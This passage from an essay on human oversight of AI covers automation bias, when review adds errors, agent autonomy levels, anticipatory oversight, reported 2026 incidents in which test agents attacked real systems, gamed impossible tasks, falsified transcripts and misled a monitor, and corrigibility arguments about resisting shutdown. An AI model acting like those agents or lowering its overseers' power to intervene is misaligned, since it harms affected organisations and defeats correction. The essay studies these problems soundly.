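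Newer experiments with chatbots suggest the same. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases. Those doctors' diagnostic scores averaged 73%, against 85% for the doctors given sound advice. All 44 had taken a course in using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, so the result weakens the case for a law that relies on awareness. The study was small and used written cases rather than real patients, but the doctors given flawed advice had an unusually good chance to become suspicious, because the advice was wrong in half of their cases.

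Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested more than 1,300 people on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. Compared with people who had no assistant, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. People who could have solved a puzzle on their own accepted the assistant's wrong answer. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Puzzles for volunteers are very different from sentencing or medicine, so the experiment is better evidence of how people defer to AI than of how strongly professionals do.

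In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that required or recommended human oversight. Some restricted fully automated decisions, others stressed that officials must be free to override the algorithm, and others demanded that the human contribution be meaningful. He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm anyway, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and to blame front-line staff when the algorithms fail. Green wanted to shift the burden of proof to agencies. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, then show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, and then submit its case to public review.

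His second criticism is plausible, but it does not follow from the experiments, which cannot show why an agency bought a system. His remedy is sound even if he is wrong about agencies' motives, because warning overseers that a system might fail does not justify approving it, just as a warning label would not justify licensing a drug that might not work.

### When review adds errors

An overseer can also fail by rejecting good advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than the better of the two alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination improved on both when people outperformed the AI, but adding people made the results worse when the AI outperformed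 them.

These experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so nearly all of them tested systems far weaker than today's, and the figure is out of date. The pattern matters more now, because AI outperforms people at many more tasks.

Even competent, careful review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose the ministry's system decides 10,000 claims and gets 5% of them wrong, which makes 500 errors. A caseworker reviews every decision. She corrects 30% of the errors, or 150, leaving 350. She also overturns 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 285 new errors. The total after review is 635 errors, 135 more than the system made on its own.

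In general, let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. In every 10,000 cases, review removes 10,000 × *c* × *e* errors and adds 10,000 × *w* × (1 − *e*). It therefore reduces errors only if

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*).

For this caseworker, the left side is 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 and the right side is 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.0285. To break even, she would have to catch 57% of the errors or wrongly overturn fewer than 1.6% of the correct decisions. The rule assumes that reversing a wrong decision makes it right, which is true if there are only two options. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one, so a reviewer in that position has to be even more accurate to break even.

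The same caseworker would be useful next to a poor system and harmful next to an excellent one:

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 600 | 240 | 1,640 |
| 5% | 500 | 150 | 285 | 635 |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 297 | 367 |

At an error rate of 1%, she could catch every error and still make matters worse, because she would spoil 297 good decisions while correcting 100 bad ones. Her figures are invented, but some real reviewers also have poor judgement about when to intervene. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done. The other 10% did better, which suggests that an agency should find out who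 its good reviewers are before it gives everyone the power to override.

Two changes can make review worthwhile. One is to send the caseworker only doubtful cases. If the system flags 1,000 claims and 30% of them are wrongly decided, she corrects 90 errors and adds 21, so total errors fall from 500 to 431. This works only if the cases the system flags as doubtful are more likely to be wrong. The other is to review decisions where a missed error is much worse than a needless reversal. If the 10,000 decisions are all refusals, the caseworker restores the benefit to 150 people who were wrongly refused it and pays 285 people who are not entitled to it. The review is worth having if wrongly losing the benefit does more than 1.9 times as much harm as a wrongful payment. Most people would put the ratio higher than that for someone who cannot work, which supports having a caseworker consider every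 refusal.

Human review also has purposes other than reducing errors. A defendant may be owed a human judge even if human judges make more mistakes. But anyone who defends review as a safety measure needs to know *c* and *w*, and very few organisations have measured either.

### A thousand targets in a day

Reviewers also need time. The clearest recent example of rapid approval comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, though the AI Act does not cover military systems. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the targeting system Maven, made by the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. People approve Maven's targets, unlike those of the weapons under discussion at the UN talks in Geneva.

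The average is alarming, but we can't infer from it how long anyone spent on a target, because staffs work in parallel and militaries prepare many targets long before a war. If fifty teams had shared the work evenly, each would have had 72 minutes per target, and the public does not know how many teams there were. Still, no single commander could have examined every strike at that rate, so most of the judgement must have come from subordinates, older files and the software.

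On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. EconoTimes reported in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime.

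The cause is in dispute. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review described several failures to Bloomberg: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan blames the AI in his headline, which goes further than the findings he describes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. President Trump had at first blamed Iran.

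The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing the findings of its independent investigation. It opened the investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cited CNN. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026), but the Pentagon had not released them by late November.

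Petraeus is probably right that a human made the final decision, but any of the failures on Bloomberg's list could still have occurred. If the file described the site as military and the images were old, an officer who carefully checked Maven's recommendation against that file would have approved it. A good check needs information from a different source than the recommendation, such as a new photograph, and someone with the time to look at it. The staff cuts and the pace of the first day would have made such a check less likely.

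Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). More AI could work as a response to over-reliance on AI, because software can compare every target with recent images without the lapses that fatigue causes in people. But if officers come to trust the verification system as they trusted the first one, they will check targets even less.

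### The irony of automation

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt with chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this keeps happening. She observed that engineers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the tasks that the engineers could not work out how to automate. People are left to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

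People are badly suited both to monitoring an automated system and to taking over from it. Research on vigilance has found that even a motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which hardly anything happens. An alarm can help, but somebody must notice when the alarm has failed. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and a sense of what the process has been doing, which an operator gets from controlling it. Emergencies also tend to be unusual, so they call for more skill than routine work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

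There is now some direct evidence of fading skill in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations that doctors carried out without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced it to help spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload might explain part of the drop. If the AI was the cause, doctors became worse within months at finding growths that it might miss.

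People may also never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant finished only slightly faster and scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was widest on questions about finding mistakes in code, the ability a supervisor of AI-written code needs most.

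Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents bring Bainbridge's problem into ordinary offices. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an agent is supposed to supervise it while getting her own work done. She has to follow its plan, choice of tools and long written reasoning, which it produces faster than she can read. Every so often it asks for permission, and after enough requests she develops approval fatigue and clicks "yes" without paying much attention.

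Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents rely on two shortcuts. They treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and they assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or makes a mistake that the tests do not cover. An agent may also conceal failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents replaced unavailable sources with others or fabricated files without telling the user.

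The damage may spread to later versions of the system, because developers train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of what they did. A tired overseer approves whatever reads well, so training on her approvals rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next overseer less careful. This happens, even if nobody intends it, whenever approval stops being a good sign that someone has checked the work.

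The argument is persuasive about attention but weaker on lasting harm. Much of the evidence that critical thinking declines comes from people's own reports, and a brain activity study that Mitchell and colleagues cite looked at people writing essays with a chatbot. Those people, like the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, were using AI to do a task rather than supervising it. An overseer who still handled difficult cases herself might lose very little. Nobody has yet observed the predicted feedback loop from start to finish.

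### Keeping overseers alert

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both developers and employers. The ones that seem most useful make people think before the system influences them. A caseworker could record her own view of a claim before seeing the system's, which prevents her from anchoring on its answer and leaves a record of how often the two differ. She could also choose when to see the recommendation, or have to answer a question, such as what evidence would change her mind, before approving a serious step. An agent could offer several options instead of one to accept or reject, and group related actions so that she can judge them as a whole. Software could check anything that needs no judgement, such as whether a date is valid.

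Other remedies do not depend on how alert a caseworker is at the moment. The ministry could enforce breaks, rotate staff, and have caseworkers regularly decide claims without AI to keep up their skills. It could also stop rewarding them for the number of files they close. Nobody should review a decision if they would benefit from approving it.

The ministry could also measure oversight, which Article 14 does not require. Software can record whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Better still, the ministry can plant known errors among the real cases and count how many the caseworkers catch, which would give it *c*. To find *w*, it would also have to include cases that it knows the system decided correctly. Otherwise, a caseworker who rejected everything would score highest. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers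 could misuse the data in performance reviews, and that a measure becomes unreliable once people try to score well on it. Users may also dislike systems designed to make them less reliant on AI, so a company that sells such a system could lose customers.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This argument is fair but limited, and the history of aviation suggests a better one. Pilots did adapt to automation, largely because airlines and regulators made them train repeatedly for emergencies in simulators. That adaptation required institutions willing to pay for it, and most offices that use AI have no equivalent.

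Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but not that they will solve the problem. They point out that an explanation can be wrong, can make people trust a system more than they should, and is of little use to someone too tired to read it. No interface can make up for the lack of time when a supervisor has four hundred files to approve by evening.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI becomes better aligned. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such alignment, and that training on human approval could reward systems for getting past careless reviewers. The objection is stronger for routine work than they allow. At a low enough error rate, reviewing every decision adds more errors than it removes, and a ministry with a system that good should stop doing it. But the ministry would first have to know that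 the error rate is low, and then notice if it rose. Both require people who can judge a sample of claims without the machine's help, so the ministry has to maintain its caseworkers' skills even after they stop approving every file.

Most of these remedies also take time. A benefits decision can wait while a caseworker writes down her own view, but an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour would be of little use if it stopped for her at each one. Baum and colleagues therefore want people to set the agent's limits before it starts.

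## Controlling agents that act without approval at each step

Suppose an agent handles forty messages an hour for the leader of a research group, and she needs half a minute to judge each one. Reviewing them all would take twenty minutes of every hour, and once she got tired she would probably approve almost anything.

She could instead review the agent's work once a week, but Baum and colleagues point out that this comes too late for some harms. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a taken slot or a minor topic, so no single refusal would alert her to a problem. But students tend to ask at short notice and so receive most of the refusals, and by the time she sees the pattern, a student has gone without supervision. Likewise, each person who received an unpublished manuscript may have had some reason to see it, so no single message would alert her, but after half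 a dozen, confidential work is in circulation and she can't get it back.

### Five roles for the user

Developers partly decide how often an agent involves its user. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, and distinguish it from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple program that runs calculations in the background all day has a lot. The paper defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role at each, and illustrates them with an agent asked for a report on the economic effects of generative AI.

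| Level | User's role | Who does the work | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and researches, and the agent helps on request | Directs every step |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide the tasks | Edits the plan and takes over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and researches, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Comments, requests changes or pauses the agent |
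| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or permission for a consequential step | Approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Reads the activity log and can use an emergency off-switch |

Level 4 seems a sensible compromise for the group leader because the agent would ask her only about serious steps, though approval fatigue is still a risk. Feng and colleagues add that the agent may not reliably recognise which steps are consequential. If it treats the manuscript as a routine attachment, for example, it will not ask her about it.

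They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They say it might be justified if developers can show that the user's involvement makes the results worse, for instance because the material is too complex for her to follow, or if the agent runs in a closed environment where its actions cannot affect the outside world.

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to keep agents at a suitable level of autonomy. An independent body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The certificate would need renewing if the developer changed the tools or the environment. Buyers could use it to see how much the agent does by itself, but a low level does not make an agent safe. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent able to do something dangerous after one simple approval is about as risky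 as one that needs no approval.

### Preventing failures and repairing them

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which aims to prevent failures before or while a system acts, from oversight, which detects failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid them next time. The AI Act uses "oversight" more broadly, to include the stop button. Oversight in the paper's narrower sense is enough when a bank discovers a fraudulent transfer in time to reverse it, but not when harm goes unnoticed or can't be undone.

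Frequent review may be adequate for the group leader's calendar, because she can rebook a meeting that the agent should not have declined. The manuscript, however, requires control, which she could exert by, for example, storing unpublished work in a folder that the agent cannot open.

Control is difficult because someone must define in advance what the system may do. A car's fuel injector works too fast for anyone to supervise, but engineers can describe the situations it will meet and build in the limits. Nobody, however, can describe every message a research group might receive. When the rules don't cover a case, a person has to use judgement, and Manheim and Homewood warn that her role may be only a formality if nobody designed the system to act on her judgement.

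Manheim and Homewood add that supervision can stop working when people use a system differently. A self-driving car may rely on an adult to take over in heavy rain, but no adult is there to do so when parents use it to send their children to school alone. They therefore want developers to show that their methods of supervision are adequate for each risk, and to admit when no existing method is.

### Setting an agenda for the agent

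Baum and colleagues propose anticipatory oversight, which divides the work between control before the agent acts and review afterwards. They start from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising automated machinery, in which the supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. People find monitoring the hardest of these to keep up, so Baum and colleagues shift most of the effort to planning and teaching beforehand and to learning afterwards.

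Managers already oversee employees by setting goals and judging results. But an employee has absorbed the norms of her profession, and her manager can ask whether she sees why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that an agent lacks this background and that talking to it may not change its behavior. They may underrate how much a language model learns about professional norms from its training text. Still, the group leader can't count on the model having learned them, so she has to write down things she would never need to tell a human secretary.

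She does this in the specification phase, by drawing up a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content:

- purposes, such as answering routine messages promptly, with an order of priority for when they conflict;
- boundaries on what the agent may do, for example that it may book meetings but may not send unpublished work outside the group;
- considerations to weigh when the rules do not settle a case, such as her duty to her students and the group's standing with collaborators;
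- triggers for handing a decision back to her, such as uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes, or a series of decisions that drifts in one direction.

Much of the agenda follows from her roles, which can conflict. A student may need urgent help on the day a funder expects a report, so she must decide which comes first or tell the agent to ask. Her rules must also allow exceptions. The agent may normally decline requests from journalists, but not one from an old collaborator who is writing for a newspaper. No list could include every such exception, so the agent also needs the reasons behind the rules.

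In the action phase, the agent works alone. Its training should make it inclined to follow the agenda, and software inside it can block certain tools. Other safeguards, such as restricted network access and automatic alarms, operate outside the agent, so they don't depend on its inclinations. When one of the triggers applies, the agent stops and hands the decision back to the group leader, so she approves actions only in the kinds of case she selected in advance.

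In the inspection phase she compares the agent's record with the agenda. She may realize from the refused meetings that she puts students before journalists, a priority she had never written down. She may also find cases that the agenda left open, and people the agent has dealt with may object to how it treated them. She then revises the agenda and the cycle begins again. This works only if she can read the record and her changes take effect before the agent repeats the mistake. Baum and colleagues note that a million machine-readable justifications would be useless to her even if every one were correct.

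### How anticipatory oversight fails

An agent could still send a collaborator's manuscript to the wrong person for several reasons. The group leader may have forgotten to mention confidentiality, which is a failure of specification. She may have explained it well, but the system reduced her explanation to a rule against sending files marked "confidential", and this file was unmarked, which is a failure of translation. If the agent received an adequate rule and broke it, the failure is one of compliance. Finally, the log may have recorded that the agent had sent out other manuscripts, but the group leader never read it, which is a failure of inspection.

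The group leader is at fault if she wrote a careless agenda or ignored the log. The provider must answer for failures of translation and compliance, and for a log that nobody could have understood. Even if nobody was at fault, the group leader is still answerable to her collaborator.

The most serious objection is that users could follow the procedure only for show. A user might sign a standard agenda, never open the log, and still have documents to show an inspector. Baum and colleagues admit that their conditions make this pretence easier to detect but don't prevent it. Their method also takes a lot of time and attention, and it could fail if the user lacks support, even if the software works perfectly.

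Baum and colleagues therefore conclude that people should not deploy a high-risk agent until they can reliably write an adequate agenda for it, read its record and revise its instructions. They believe that current agents do not meet these conditions, and cite a study of deployed agents that found eleven kinds of failure, including obeying people other than their owners. Postponement seems right for an agent that closes benefit claims, because its failures would harm claimants, but it would be excessive for one that only books meetings.

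### The case against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) takes a stricter position on agents than Mitchell and Ghosh's later work on tired overseers. It defines fully autonomous agents as "systems capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". In less autonomous agents, a model may choose which tools to use, which steps to take and when to stop, but developers have written every function it can call, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code may get around that block in a way they did not foresee.

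Mitchell and colleagues compared the benefits and risks of greater autonomy for values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits increase with autonomy, because users can hand over more work. But early errors carry over into later steps, and actions that are harmless individually can combine to cause damage. People can write safeguards in advance only for the problems they foresee. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit that required full autonomy, so they recommend agents that leave people some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, but people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

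The argument's weak point is its definition of full autonomy. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, and if that alone makes them fully autonomous, the argument rules out a common and useful tool. If an agent must also act "beyond predefined constraints" to count, the argument rules out only unconfined agents, and a coding agent in a sealed environment is acceptable. This second reading is more plausible, but it means that whether an agent is acceptable depends on whether its constraints hold.

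In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) argue against a different kind of system, AI that can develop its own objectives and operates without responsible human oversight. Hardly anyone would defend such a system, partly because its definition already rules out responsible oversight. Their replies to opponents are more informative. Some philosophers argue, following Kant, that a truly autonomous agent would act morally. Adewumi and colleagues reply that humans are autonomous and have still waged wars for generations. They answer those who trust developers' safety measures by citing experiments in which models tried to disable oversight when researchers strongly pushed them to pursue a goal.

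Another objection is that involving people slows progress. Adewumi and colleagues respond that removing people would deprive them of a meaningful contribution. That is a real loss, but it would not persuade a patient waiting for a treatment that an agent could find sooner. A better reply is that people can keep control without approving every step. This reply also applies when human review adds errors, because the ministry can stop having caseworkers approve each claim and still be able to set the agent's limits and switch it off.

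Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that AGI would inherently be fully autonomous. They answer that if people build AGI, they should build it without full autonomy, which assumes that AGI doesn't require full autonomy.

### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It meant to isolate each agent from the others and from the outside world. The evaluation organisation METR later sent investigators to OpenAI, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a shared internal service. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the AI company where Mitchell and her co-authors worked when they wrote their paper.

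The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks. Many had mistakenly been given an impossible task and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The numbers are approximate because METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable, and its data lacked some of the activity.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already used the same service to communicate in May and compromised it in early July, which led to an outage. Developers are supposed to tighten limits on agents when inspection uncovers warnings like these, but whatever OpenAI changed was not enough.

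OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic then found a fourth incident and published a fuller assessment. In all four, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic had also switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

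Clearer instructions would probably have helped one model, Claude Opus 4.7, whose case was a failure of specification in Baum and colleagues' terms. The model recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name matched the fictional target's. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

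Claude Mythos 5 was harder to stop. It released malicious software that 15 real systems installed, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took such statements as evidence of what its models believed, but later concluded that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that it was not in a simulation. In reruns, making the situation look more real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its conduct and that of the OpenAI agents that knew they were exceeding their task both resemble failures of compliance, so better wording cannot be the only protection against such agents.

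The fourth incident shows what can happen when an agent has no way to hand a task back. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Developers could let an agent report that a task seems impossible and end the attempt without penalty. This would take little effort and might also have helped with OpenAI's impossible tasks.

Inspection was also slow. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed the relevant records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The records can also be misleading. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 record, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.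 Inspectors therefore need evidence of an agent's actions that doesn't come from the agent itself.

Both companies had relied on a closed environment, one situation that Feng and colleagues thought might justify full autonomy. That justification still makes sense only if someone tests whether the environment is closed and other safeguards remain in case it isn't. An autonomy certificate would not have helped, because it would have applied to the environment the developers thought they had.

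The incidents support Mitchell and colleagues' worry about agents that run their own code beyond the limits people set. But nobody had decided to build an unconfined agent, so a ban that covered only agents designed without constraints would have missed these agents. A rule against full autonomy should therefore require developers to demonstrate that the constraints work. The Claude models did their damage while pursuing tasks people had assigned, and Anthropic found no goals beyond those tasks, so the models would not count as fully autonomous under Adewumi and colleagues' definition.

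Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack, and that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The setting was unusual, but Anthropic also reports that Claude Fable 5 found excuses for price-fixing in a business test, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions with it, so isolation was not the problem there.

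In a simulation of an incident involving Mythos 5, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, though Anthropic is cautious about what a simulation can show. Anthropic has since added monitors that block dangerous actions while an agent is running, and these reliably caught the behaviour in tests. Even if the true rate were only 3%, an agent with real access and nobody watching would need such monitors, because it might run for a day or more before anyone read its log.

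## Whether an AI accepts correction

Monitors and stop buttons protect people only if the agent doesn't get around them. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) linked meaningful human control to a question an engineer might ask: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" A programmer can fix ordinary software by stopping the program and rewriting it. A capable agent might prevent this by disabling its off-switch, copying itself to another server or persuading its operators that nothing is wrong.

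Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. At a minimum, a corrigible agent must

- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive them;
- repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the fault; and
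- preserve people's ability to correct it and shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

These conditions require much more than obeying a stop command. An agent breaks the rule against manipulation if it always stops on request but writes reports so reassuring that nobody ever asks it to stop. Soares and colleagues thought that failing to achieve corrigibility would be reason enough to abandon a project.

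Whether an AI accepts correction would matter even if engineers got its goals right the first time. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) points out that people's wishes may change, and that an agent built to serve their old wishes might go on serving them.

### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

If an agent chooses whatever best achieves its goal, and it can usually achieve more by running than by stopping, it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown even if it has no fear of death. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The agent also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because a later version with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. It may fully understand that its programmers meant to give it another goal, but that knowledge alone gives it no reason to adopt that goal.

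Soares and colleagues object to penalising the agent for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button, because it would then have a reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that fall outside the definition of deception. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They wanted an agent with no incentive to resist, because a clever agent with that incentive may find a way past the restraints.

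Thornley made the problem precise with three theorems. They concern an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. Roughly, they state that

- an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent that prefers shutdown will try to cause it;
- an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences; and
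- an agent patient enough to be useful will accept costs now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the higher the costs it will accept.

The theorems assume conditions that seem harmless, such as that an agent's preference between two options doesn't change when a third becomes available. An agent that reliably leaves the shutdown button alone must violate at least one of these conditions, so Thornley treats them as a list engineers can check for one to give up.

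An agent can have an incentive to avoid correction even if it means well. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, treats the human power to override an agent as an obstacle to its goal. Suppose the agent expects to achieve *X* if nobody interferes, people intervene with probability *v*, and an intervention reduces what it achieves by *L*. It then expects *X* − *vL*, so lowering *v* helps it whatever its goal is. An agent devoted to human welfare could not reach its goal by killing everyone, but it could lower *v* without hurting anyone, by making itself indispensable or by influencing the few people able to stop it. Humanity would then keep its formal authority over the agent but never use it. Clark puts the staff of the leading laboratories and their regulators at very roughly 20,000, so any harm to their independence of mind would barely change the sum of everyone's welfare.

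Clark's argument applies only to an agent that has a complete ranking of outcomes, treats its goal as settled, and sees no benefit in correction, such as having overseers catch its mistakes. It also fails for some welfare goals, such as one that counts people's control over their own affairs as part of their welfare. Even where an agent has an incentive to make intervention less likely, that incentive may be too weak to be worth acting on. Clark gave eight current models the premises in abstract form and asked what followed. Six concluded in most of their answers that such an agent has a reason to make intervention less likely. Models can evidently work out the argument, but this does not show that any of them would act on it.

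Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that such arguments establish a danger of catastrophe. A real agent may have many goals, and a catastrophe would frustrate a lot of them. An agent that would prefer to keep running might also change its preference once someone asks it to stop, either because it cares what people want or because the request is a sign that something is wrong. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when he tells it to. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that we can infer little about how a particular agent will behave from what most possible goals would favour.

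These are good objections to the claim that the theorems predict what a given model will do, but developers still have to train models to accept correction. They suggest two ways to approach that problem. An agent might accept correction because it thinks the human may know better, or because it values accepting correction for its own sake.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when an agent would leave its off-switch enabled because people may know better. In their model, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human. The robot wants whatever is best for her but is unsure of *U*, which may be negative. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

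A robot that decides alone will act if its average estimate of *U*, written E[*U*], is above zero, and otherwise switch itself off. It can therefore expect

max(E[*U*], 0).

If it waits and the human judges perfectly, she allows the action only when *U* is positive, so the robot can expect

E[max(*U*, 0)].

Waiting is never worse, because max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[*U*] and 0. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

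Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. If the robot acts at once, its expected value is 9 − 2 = 7. If it waits for a human with perfect judgment, she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so the expected value is 9. The robot does better to leave the switch alone, even though the action is probably fine. This works only because her decision carries information about *U*. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no reason to welcome it.

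Real people make mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the action is worth +10, and let the human judge wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 20(1 − *p*)*e*, while acting at once is worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*). For any *p* above two-thirds, where acting beats switching off, the robot does better to wait only if

*e* < 20(1 − *p*) / (20 − 10*p*).

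| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which waiting still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. As the robot grows more confident, it has less to learn from the human and will tolerate fewer mistakes from her. Likewise, the more accurate the welfare ministry's system was, the more accurate the caseworker had to be for her review to help. The ministry can decide to stop reviewing every claim, but an agent that reasons like the robot would make that decision for the ministry.

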